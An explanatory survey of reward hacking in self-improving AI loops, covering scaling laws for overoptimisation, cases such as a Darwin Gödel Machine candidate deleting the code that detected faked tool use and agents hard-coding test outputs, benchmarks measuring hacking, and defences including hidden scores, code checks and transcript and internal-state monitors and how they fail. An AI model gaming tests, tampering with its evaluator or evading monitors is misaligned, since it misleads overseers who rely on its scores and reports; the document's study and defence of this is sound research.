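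In one method, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gain in true score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, it would peak at 1.00 with about 147 answers to choose from. It would still be 0.95 with 1,000 answers, but only 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, a similar curve fitted: d(α − β ln d).

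Noise alone doesn't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus normally distributed noise, the shrinkage formula for lucky scores applies, so a higher proxy score still means a higher true score on average, though the difference is smaller than it appears. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on answers whose quality rises with length may keep rewarding extra length after it stops improving quality.

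These experiments are several years old, and the models in them were too weak to manipulate their evaluator deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

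Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. They tested the scaling with a true-score model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

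With 100 comparisons and p equal to 1, the ceiling is about 3.3σ. Best-of-n sampling can reach it with around 550 answers, and generating more can't raise it. Roughly doubling the ceiling, to 6.2σ, would take 100 million comparisons. Loops that edit harnesses have no obvious equivalent of K, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but there too a small amount of feedback can probably support only a limited amount of search.

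### Hacking as an equilibrium

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that hacking follows from limited evaluation itself, so fixing individual hacks will never end it. The paper adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

In Wang and Huang's version, an output has N qualities, and the evaluator covers only K of them. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if quality i had the weight

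- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluator covers it
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

Here wᵢ is how much people value the quality, rᵢ is how much the evaluator rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the score, rather than what people want, drives the agent. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the qualities outside the evaluation, and that the result is worse than it could have been.

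Suppose people value passing tests and maintainability equally, but the score covers only the tests. Let all the weights be 1, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is then 50/50. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the tests, and the total value is 5% below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99% on the tests, and the total value is 23% below the ideal. The loss is inevitable in both cases, but its size depends heavily on λ, which Wang and Huang don't measure.

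Wang and Huang's proof also relies on a stronger assumption than it appears to. They say that any evaluator that reports fewer numbers than there are qualities will distort the agent's effort, and that a single overall score is the worst case. But a single score can depend on every quality. In the example, a score that added test results and maintainability with equal weight would lead the agent to split its effort evenly. By their formula, the distortion comes from leaving qualities out or weighting them wrongly, however many numbers the evaluator reports. Real scores often leave qualities out, as METR found when maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed their tests. However, that is an observation about current benchmarks and doesn't follow from the axioms.

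Another assumption is that qualities compete for effort, but some improve together. For example, a better file-editing tool may make code both more correct and easier to maintain. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the effect, and that the model doesn't apply when the evaluation covers every quality, as formal verification can.

Wang and Huang also argue that hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that checks five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This count gives a rare, trivial interaction as much weight as a crucial one. Tests of the finished task also catch many bad interactions, even if no one has listed them. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities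 the evaluation doesn't cover, but they leave this experiment to future work.

The model best explains neglect, such as code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain. It is less useful for explaining candidates that make the score itself false.

### Fitting the tests

The simplest way to fit a harness to its tests is to add hints about particular tasks, such as a line in the prompt that names the file containing a benchmark's bug. The hint raises the score and keeps it high when the loop repeats the task, but it doesn't help on other tasks. The mechanical check in *Veritas* is meant to prevent this by rejecting edits that name a task.

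Shao and colleagues document a related case in which an agent reused a known answer. The task was to discover a good sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The best solution, with 60 comparisons, was publicly available. The agent submitted it and received full marks, although the record of its run showed no independent search.

Whether submitting a published sorting network counts as reward hacking depends on the intended goal. The published network would satisfy someone who only needed a sorting network, but it doesn't show whether the agent can discover one itself. A loop that uses the task to choose between agents needs evidence of that ability, since later tasks may have no published answer.

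### Gaps in the scoring rule

A scoring rule can also contain gaps that let a candidate score well without doing what people wanted. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, one of the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve described a program that created its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length", which the evaluator then relied on. Other programs got high scores by returning an unexpected type of value. AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluation function, but that doesn't prevent these exploits when the function accepts whatever the candidate returns without checking it.

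Wang and Huang's model doesn't predict this kind of hack. It implies that no distortion can occur when a goal has only one quality, because there is no other quality to neglect. But a program can report a false length even when the only goal is a larger list.

Agents can exploit other gaps without programming tricks. Dharna and colleagues describe agents learning to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where they earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some units had shields that recharged. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, because this earned more reward than destroying the units.

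### Exploiting the environment

Sometimes the score measures the right outcome, but the environment allows an unintended way of reaching it. In other experiments with the same StarCraft battles, the agents earned reward for winning. Their results improved, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's own computer player then took over and fought competently for them, so they won without learning to fight.

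The researchers closed this loophole by changing how the environment handled its boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classed the case as a flawed objective if the researchers had penalised the behaviour in the reward instead. Whether a loophole counts as a gap in the scoring rule or a weakness in the environment therefore depends partly on where people fix it.

The environment can include things nobody thought of as part of the experiment. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a physical circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly without generating a stable signal of its own. It had become a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond measurement to earn a high score.

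### Interfering with the measurement

A candidate can also disable part of the system that measures it. Skalse and colleagues treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking because it raises the proxy score while leaving the true result unchanged or worse.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a case from a separate experiment meant to stop an agent from making up the results of tools it had never run. The software around the agent added markers whenever a tool really ran. If the model wrote these markers itself, it was imitating a tool call, and the evaluator counted this against it.

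One candidate removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector could then no longer recognise made-up tool use, so the candidate scored highly without solving the problem. The developers call this "objective hacking". Another line of candidates made real progress on the same task. It first improved the records of tool use and later tried methods such as deleting made-up results from the agent's output.

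The hack was possible because the loop could edit code that the detector relied on. The only protection was an unenforced rule in the instructions. AlphaEvolve's list trick got around an evaluator without changing it, whereas this candidate removed a part that the evaluator needed.

Wang and Huang conjecture that agents begin to undermine their evaluators only above some threshold of capability, when further honest work brings too little benefit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine case, interference took one edit to a file that the agent was already allowed to change, which suggests that such a threshold may be very low when interference is easy. The case doesn't refute their conjecture, which concerns outputs that are hard to evaluate rather than edits to the measuring code, but it is a reason not to rely on an agent being too weak to interfere.

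### Whether the agent must intend the hack

Several of these hacks, including the evolved radio circuit, clearly involved no intention. Dharna and colleagues also recount a 2001 experiment on self-copying computer programs. The researchers tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent, but copying speeds still rose because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. Selection alone produced behaviour that would look like deliberate deception in a person.

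It is harder to judge the intentions of a language model that edits code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine case, a comment in the new code describes using a "structured format instead of text markers". The model may have written this to disguise the removal of the detector, or it may have been tidying the code and ignored or forgotten the instruction. The edit alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the loop would have rewarded it either way.

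Shao and colleagues don't require intent for reward hacking. They point out that ordinary, permitted actions such as searching the web or reusing stored results can make a score misleading, and that a faulty evaluator can award credit even if the agent did nothing strategic. This standard is more useful for a loop that chooses between candidates, because an accidental hack distorts the choice as much as a deliberate one.

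Intent matters more when people decide what to do next. If a hack was an accident, fixing the evaluator may be enough until the search finds another weakness. A model that knowingly broke an instruction may look for a way around the fix and hide what it is doing. People would also have reason to distrust its other work, including edits that passed every check.

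## How common reward hacking is and what reduces it

Most large studies count reward hacks by comparing a visible score with a hidden one that comes closer to the intended goal. If only the visible score improves, they count the run as a hack. Researchers can apply this rule to thousands of runs, but they also end up counting some honest failures as hacks.

### Gaps between visible and hidden tests

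Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents build 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Agents received a written specification, starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may need both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference programs pass both sets. The measure is

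gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates depends mostly on how many hidden tests they passed. One agent built a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that a join had added.

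Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code. The body gives 27 and specifies that this is the trend in the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed. Program size poorly predicts the gap in any single run, since the fit accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

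Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

None of the three search strategies that Zhao and colleagues compared removed the gap either. They tested a single chain of revisions; Autoresearch, a chain that keeps its best version; and AIDE, a tree search that branches from the best version so far. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three. The gap was largest with Autoresearch for OpenAI's Codex and with AIDE for the open-source agent OpenCode. Longer searches did not reliably narrow the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

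A run on the C compiler task shows how selection can cause reward hacking. The search had already found a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It instead selected a version containing a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

More thorough visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. The database has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points.

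*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier workshop study from the same company, Weco AI, measured hacking in code optimisation. Three models worked for 100 steps on each of 43 GPU kernels (small programs for graphics chips) and 10 algorithm problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own, and the hidden measure was how fast a whole model using it trained. For the algorithm problems, they saw results on a few test cases, and the hidden measure used the full set.

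In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations, only the visible measure improved. For the kernels, the gap between the visible and hidden success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. One would expect this if real improvements become harder to find but ways of fitting the visible measure do not.

### Hacking or honest failure

These numbers don't measure how often agents cheat. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together. Kezendirane (2026) objects in *Hacking or Just Failing?* that SpecBench still counts the whole gap as reward hacking.

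The objection is strong, because harder hidden tests produce a gap even without reward hacking. Suppose an honest agent gets each feature right 95% of the time, each visible test needs one feature, and each hidden test needs five. If errors are independent, the agent passes 95% of the visible tests and 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points. If tests of larger programs depend on more features, the gap will also grow with program size.

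Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a test suite other than SpecBench's. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones, although no one had tuned it to either. Nearly all of this 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which its original test suite didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but it looks more like a missed requirement. Autonomous agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, so missed requirements on this scale would explain only part of their gap.

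The kernel results have a similar problem. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster. Small timing errors could hide that gain, and the study would then record honest work as a hack.

Kezendirane distinguishes reward hacking from honest mistakes by undoing the suspected manipulation and scoring the result again. The agent must match orders with delivery records, and its score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. In each of three scripted examples, the agent scores 1.0 but has handled only half of the orders correctly. Restoring the removed orders or clearing the false marks lowers the score to 0.5. If the agent tried every order and made mistakes, there is nothing to undo and the score stays at 1.0.

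In 60 runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this method found 12 successful exploits and 29 honest failures whose scores were also too high. Counting every inflated score as a hack would have wrongly included the honest failures. The method requires someone to list the possible manipulations in advance.

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, distinguishes cheating from incompetence by using tests that contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass only by breaking the instructions, so any pass counts as a cheat, while an incompetent agent fails. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents hack when honest work can succeed. It also can't detect the most common failure in SpecBench, where agents neglect how features work together. An agent might also pass because it assumed that the tests were right and the instructions were out of date.

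Estimates of how often agents reward hack depend heavily on the setting and the definition. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its AI judges labelled about 57% of runs as reward hacking. Kezendirane cites a benchmark with more natural shortcuts, on which 13 leading models had exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied ordinary use and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions. Reward hacking is probably more common in an improvement loop than in ordinary use, because the loop makes many attempts and keeps the ones that score well.

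### Selecting on a score the agent can't see

One remedy is to let the agent work towards one score and judge the agent by another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, did this in a system called AIDE², which improves an agent that itself improves code. Each round works as follows:

1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version's code.
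2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget. It sees a visible score for every solution it tries.
3. It submits one solution for each task.
4. The system scores the submissions on data the new version never sees and averages the results into a grade.
5. If the grade beats the best so far, the new version replaces the old one.

The tasks involve training models, solving combinatorial problems and improving other agents' harnesses. An agent that submits solutions fitted to the visible data gets a low grade, so the outer loop favours agents whose solutions also work on unseen data.

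In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best version on the visible score. Noise probably explains some of these results, but a loop that selected on the visible score would have accepted those rewrites. This seems to be the most direct evidence that the separate score affects which agents are kept.

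Hidden data becomes a less reliable test after being reused for 99 comparisons, so results on other benchmarks are a better measure of the final agent. Srikanth and colleagues tried four, and the final agent matched or beat the human-built agent on all of them. On ALE-Bench, for instance, the final agent scored 1,790, compared with 1,511 for the human-built agent and 1,536 for the starting agent.

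Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which the loop had not used for selection. They placed each optimised kernel in programs that train three kinds of model, which gave 38 combinations of kernel and program. They counted a combination as a hack if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast on its own but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The table shows the counts that their percentages imply, with the uncertainty from having only 38 combinations.

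| Agent | Hacks out of 38 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 21 | 55% | 40–70% |
| Best agent at step 47 | 15 | 39% | 26–55% |
| Final agent (step 85) | 12 | 32% | 19–47% |
| Human-built agent | 15 | 39% | 26–55% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is 24 points before rounding. If the combinations are independent, its standard error is

√(0.553 × 0.447/38 + 0.316 × 0.684/38) = 0.110

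or 11 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2 to 45 points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a 6% chance of a difference at least this large in either direction if the two agents really hacked equally often. The final agent's advantage over the human-built one is only three combinations, with an interval from −14 to 29 points, so the data can't show which of them hacks less.

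Every agent faced the same combinations, so comparing results combination by combination would better show whether the fall was due to chance. If exactly nine combinations changed, all from hack to no hack, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 0.4% of the time. If 17 changed from hack to no hack and eight changed the other way, the net fall would be the same, but the figure would be 11%. Srikanth and colleagues don't report which combinations changed. The 38 combinations also share three training programs, so they provide less information than 38 independent cases would.

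Even if the fall is real, its cause is unclear. Srikanth and colleagues didn't run a comparison loop that selected on the visible score, and they say the results don't identify which rewrites mattered. Every time the final agent asks its model for code, it tells the model that a private test will score the solution and that it should prefer robust approaches, which might explain part of the change. The agent also gained a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed the rule on finished runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. The measured rate could also fall if the agent left more kernels no faster than before, since a kernel with no gain can't count as a hack.

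Separate scores mainly protect against solutions tailored to the visible tests. They don't help if both scores have the same flaw, or if an agent can change the code that calculates them. In one task, the hidden scoring script failed on every test case whenever one crashed, and the final agent added a patch that prevented this. The patch was sensible, but an agent with that much influence over its own scoring could also have made a harmful change.

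### Constraints, penalties and code checks

People can also close particular loopholes. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, first covers scores that combine several measures. If AlphaEvolve raises one measure without improving the others, the guide recommends lowering that measure's weight. Finding the right weight may take two or three trial runs.

It also warns about penalties that are too small. Suppose the objective is

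objective = score − w × number of violations

and breaking a rule once can raise the score by 10. Any w below 10 makes the violation worthwhile. The guide suggests a much larger penalty and, if that doesn't work, an explicit instruction that a solution breaking the rule is invalid. But nobody knows in advance how much a future candidate could gain from a violation. Code that rejects every violation is safer, unless the search needs to pass through invalid solutions to reach good ones, as in the hyperplane problem.

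For exploits of the evaluator, the guide recommends several checks:

- search the candidate's code for forbidden functions, such as those that give access to the operating system
- confirm that nothing outside the editable part of the program has changed
- run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs
- investigate programs that finish in microseconds, since they may contain hard-coded answers
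- keep the scoring code in a file the model can't see

These safeguards target false measurements and tampering, and some would have stopped hacks that have happened. A check for changes outside the editable part could have protected the markers that the Darwin Gödel Machine's candidate removed. The AlphaEvolve program that redefined the length of a list needed none of the forbidden functions, but checking the type of the returned value would have caught it. The guide also recommends fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable but give candidates a fixed target to fit, so its advice to test the winners on held-out data is important.

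Google Cloud provides no measurements of how well this works, but Kezendirane's experiment gives some idea. Two simple rules, one for each known way to cheat, caught all 14 runs in which the agent tried to cheat and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. The rules could not detect a third method, in which the agent added easy extra orders to its list to raise the share completed.

### Asking the agent to check itself

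The workshop study tested a step called retrospection. At certain points in the search, the model reviews the versions tried so far, with their code changes and scores, and assesses whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If it flags exploitation, the system adds a warning to later prompts. Retrospection doesn't change the tests or the scoring method.

| When the model reviews its work | Hacking, GPU kernels | Hacking, algorithm problems |
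|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score had the lowest hacking rate on the kernels but the highest on the algorithm problems. Reviewing at those points seems sensible because that is when a hack would first benefit the agent, so the mixed result is hard to interpret. The random reviews are just as hard to interpret, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% do not. That result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

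*BAITBENCH* also found no benefit from requiring agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it and give a short reason. Agents hacked in 40 of 71 runs (56.3%) with this step, compared with 35 of 63 (55.6%) without it.

Self-review could in principle catch any kind of hack the model recognises, but the model has to find fault with its own work, and the loop still rewards the higher score. Explicit rules may work better in some settings. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents rarely hacked in early experiments when the instructions prohibited it, though an instruction did not stop the Darwin Gödel Machine's candidate from hacking.

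### Monitoring transcripts

A monitor is a separate model that reads the record of an agent's run and looks for reward hacking. It can detect methods that leave no sign in the score, such as opening an answer file. METR (2025) tested monitors on agent transcripts that people had reviewed, and the best had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen run with hacking a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

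Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking. Whether that is good enough depends on how common hacking is. If r is the share of runs with a hack, c the share of hacks the monitor catches, and f the share of honest runs it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

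rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of runs that contain a hack and 5% of runs that don't. If 2% of 10,000 runs contain a hack, it raises 190 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms are correct. If half the runs contain a hack, 95% are correct. The monitor could therefore be useful on a benchmark with many shortcuts but raise too many false alarms in ordinary work, where hacks are rarer.

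False alarms also add up because a loop runs each candidate on many tasks. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest runs and its errors are independent, a candidate that does 60 tasks honestly has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of at least one false alarm. A rule that discards any candidate with a flagged run would therefore discard almost every honest one. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would discard 45% of them. It makes more sense to compare a candidate's number of alarms with the number that honest runs usually produce, or to have people investigate the alarms for the few candidates that the loop might adopt.

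Those investigations are harder when transcripts are long. Li and colleagues built HackBench from 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is part of a hack. In 41 records the agents hacked on their own. In the other 128, the researchers had a model insert a hack into an honest run and update the later outputs to match. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of a hack. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69%, but only 55% of its flags were correct. Every record in HackBench contains a hack, so it doesn't measure how often these monitors would flag commands in an honest run.

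Kezendirane tested that directly, using honest failures as the difficult cases. The table below covers the 14 runs with attempted exploits and the 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Exploits caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt that judges actions by their effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt that lists two forbidden actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
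| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, list prompt | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the small model's prompt made it miss fewer hacks but raise more false alarms. The more capable model distinguished hacks from legitimate behavior better, but it still missed at least five of the 14 hacks in this comparison.

Monitoring worked less well on the trick of adding easy extra orders, which no prompt mentioned. Gemini usually described correctly what the agent had done, yet it flagged none of five cases and then none of 25 new ones, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. Llama flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described things that had not happened, so its success may have been a coincidence. Both results suggest that a monitor may not recognise a hack nobody has described to it.

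Monitoring is also expensive. Hall and Thompson recount METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and other files. METR also warned that one of those models often accepted the reviewed agent's point of view.

### Monitoring a model's internal states

A monitor can also examine a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it produces each token. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) wanted to have such a monitor ready before a model began to hack. They started with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that almost never hacked their coding tasks. They had another model write example solutions that used an exploit, considered one and rejected it, or never considered one, then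 ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and recorded its internal states.

They then trained a small network to compress those states into a short summary, and to use it to predict the next summary and estimate how likely each token was to be part of a hack. Without examples of rejected exploits, the monitor might have reacted to any mention of cheating.

Next they froze the monitor and applied it to a later version of the model, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning despite an instruction not to. For example, it would return an object that tested as equal to any expected answer. Across 553 responses, the monitor caught every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because an AI judge found passages about exploiting the tests in ten of the responses that triggered them. In one, the model had decided to cheat but ran out of space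 before submitting any code.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor to change the model's behaviour. When a token looked suspicious, they adjusted the model's internal state to lower the hacking score. On 64 problems, the hacking rate fell from 37.5% to zero. The number of honest solutions that passed rose from 12 to 14, but more responses ended without an answer.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu reduced the model's reward in response to the monitor's alarms, hacking stayed near zero over 720 training steps in all three runs, and the model solved more problems honestly than it did without the monitor. A much simpler detector did about as well. When they instead trained the model directly to lower the monitor's score, the monitor stopped working. By step 720, it no longer flagged text containing known hacks, because training had changed the internal states it relied on.

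Ordinary training can also weaken such monitors. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that a detector could become less reliable as training went on, while a refitted one worked well at every stage. Refitting requires new labelled examples, so someone still has to identify hacks in another way.

Loops that edit only a harness avoid this cause of decay because the model's weights stay fixed. In these loops, a monitor of the model's internal states could help detect known exploits, including interference with the tests. It is less likely to detect an agent that neglects part of the task without considering a shortcut, as in most of SpecBench's failures. It also requires access to the internal states, which companies don't usually give to customers who use a model over the internet. If the loop discards every candidate the monitor flags, it may keep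 candidates that hack in ways the monitor can't detect. Using the monitor only for occasional audits, and keeping the results out of the score, would reduce this risk.

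## How the candidates lose diversity

An improvement loop can stall because all its candidates have become versions of the same design, even if the evaluator is sound and no candidate exploits it. This can happen because of how the loop selects candidates or because the model that proposes them keeps generating the same ideas.

### Why a search needs variety

Suppose a loop is searching for a way to predict house prices. An untuned decision-tree method scores 0.80, and tuning can take it to 0.82. An untuned neural network scores 0.74, but several rounds of tuning would take it to 0.88. A loop that keeps only the highest scorer drops the neural network after the first round and ends at 0.82. The same rule would have dropped two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, because they scored below their parents.

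Variety also protects a search against ideas that the agent can't carry out. If each of five ideas has an independent 40% chance of failing, all five fail about 1% of the time. If all five are the same idea and fail for the same reason, the chance is 40%. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) describes a case from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning contests. On two contests, agents told to propose similar ideas kept choosing the language model T5 and ran out of time trying to get it working. Agents without that instruction sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods.

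The two contests were part of a controlled experiment with 22 contests and ten attempts at each. Asking for similar ideas lowered the share of attempts that earned a medal from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method, and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another. The two T5 contests account for about half of the fall. The prompt that asked for similar ideas also left out a request to make later ideas more complex, so a lack of variety may not explain all of the rest.

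Across 11,000 runs with six language models, agents whose first ideas covered a wider mix of model types also won more medals (r = 0.57). But stronger language models may both produce more varied ideas and program better. *FML-bench* (2025) found that more exploratory agents tended to do better when they used the same language model, but variety was not decisive when the same agent used different language models. Variety probably helps, but by less than the correlation suggests.

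### How selection narrows the candidates

Suppose a loop holds 100 candidates with different scores. To fill the next generation, it picks two candidates at random, copies the better one, and repeats this 100 times. The copies are exact, so no new ideas enter. A copy falls outside the best candidate's line only if both picks do. The share outside the line therefore squares with each generation, starting from 0.99, and the line's expected share after n generations is

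1 − 0.99^(2ⁿ)

| Generation | Share descended from the best candidate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 27.5% |
| 7 | 72.4% |
| 8 | 92.4% |
| 9 | 99.4% |

After five generations the population still looks varied, but by the ninth it consists almost entirely of copies of the best candidate. Copying the best of three random picks would bring their share above 99% in six generations. Copying at random, with no selection, would also leave the descendants of a single candidate, but only after about 200 generations on average.

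The formula describes average outcomes and leaves out chance. In about one run in five, the best candidate's lineage dies out early because random selection misses it. Another lineage then takes over, so the population still loses diversity.

Real loops edit the copies, which introduces new designs, but a promising, unfinished design is still at a disadvantage. In the example, the best candidate is copied twice on average, while one that outscores only a fifth of the others is copied 0.4 times on average and has about a two-in-three chance of not being copied at all.

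### Measuring diversity

One measure is Shannon entropy. People sort the candidates into families of methods and calculate

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of candidates in family i. Nine agents working on nine different methods give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven of them use one method and the other two use one each, entropy falls to 0.99 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the effective number of families, which is 9 in the first case and about 2 in the second.

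A 5–4 split between two methods also gives 0.99 bits, although it leaves the search with two well-tested options instead of one favourite and two outliers. The largest family's share is therefore worth reporting too. It is 78% for the 7–1–1 split and 56% for the 5–4 split. Entropy also depends on the number of candidates (with five, it can't exceed 2.32 bits) and on how finely people divide them into families.

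The result also depends on which candidates go into the calculation. Audran-Reiss and colleagues calculated entropy over an agent's ideas for all the contests together, so an agent that never varied its method within a contest could still score well by using different methods for different contests. They also counted the model types among an agent's first five ideas for each contest, which avoids this problem. The three stronger language models averaged 3.5 types and the three weaker ones 2.8.

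Embeddings let researchers measure diversity without defining families. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked five experts which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse. The average distance between proposals matched the experts' judgments in 81% of comparisons. The Vendi score, which estimates an effective number of distinct texts from their similarities, matched them in 87%.

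A third measure compares what candidates do. One simple version is the share of tasks that exactly one of two agents solves. If each solves 50 of 100 tasks, this share is 0% when they solve the same 50 and 100% when they solve no tasks in common. The measure can show that two agents with very different code behave alike. Noise produces some difference even between identical agents, so a small difference may mean nothing.

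### How narrow the proposals are

Selection would do less harm if the model proposing changes kept supplying new ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. The average similarity between answers from different models was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82.

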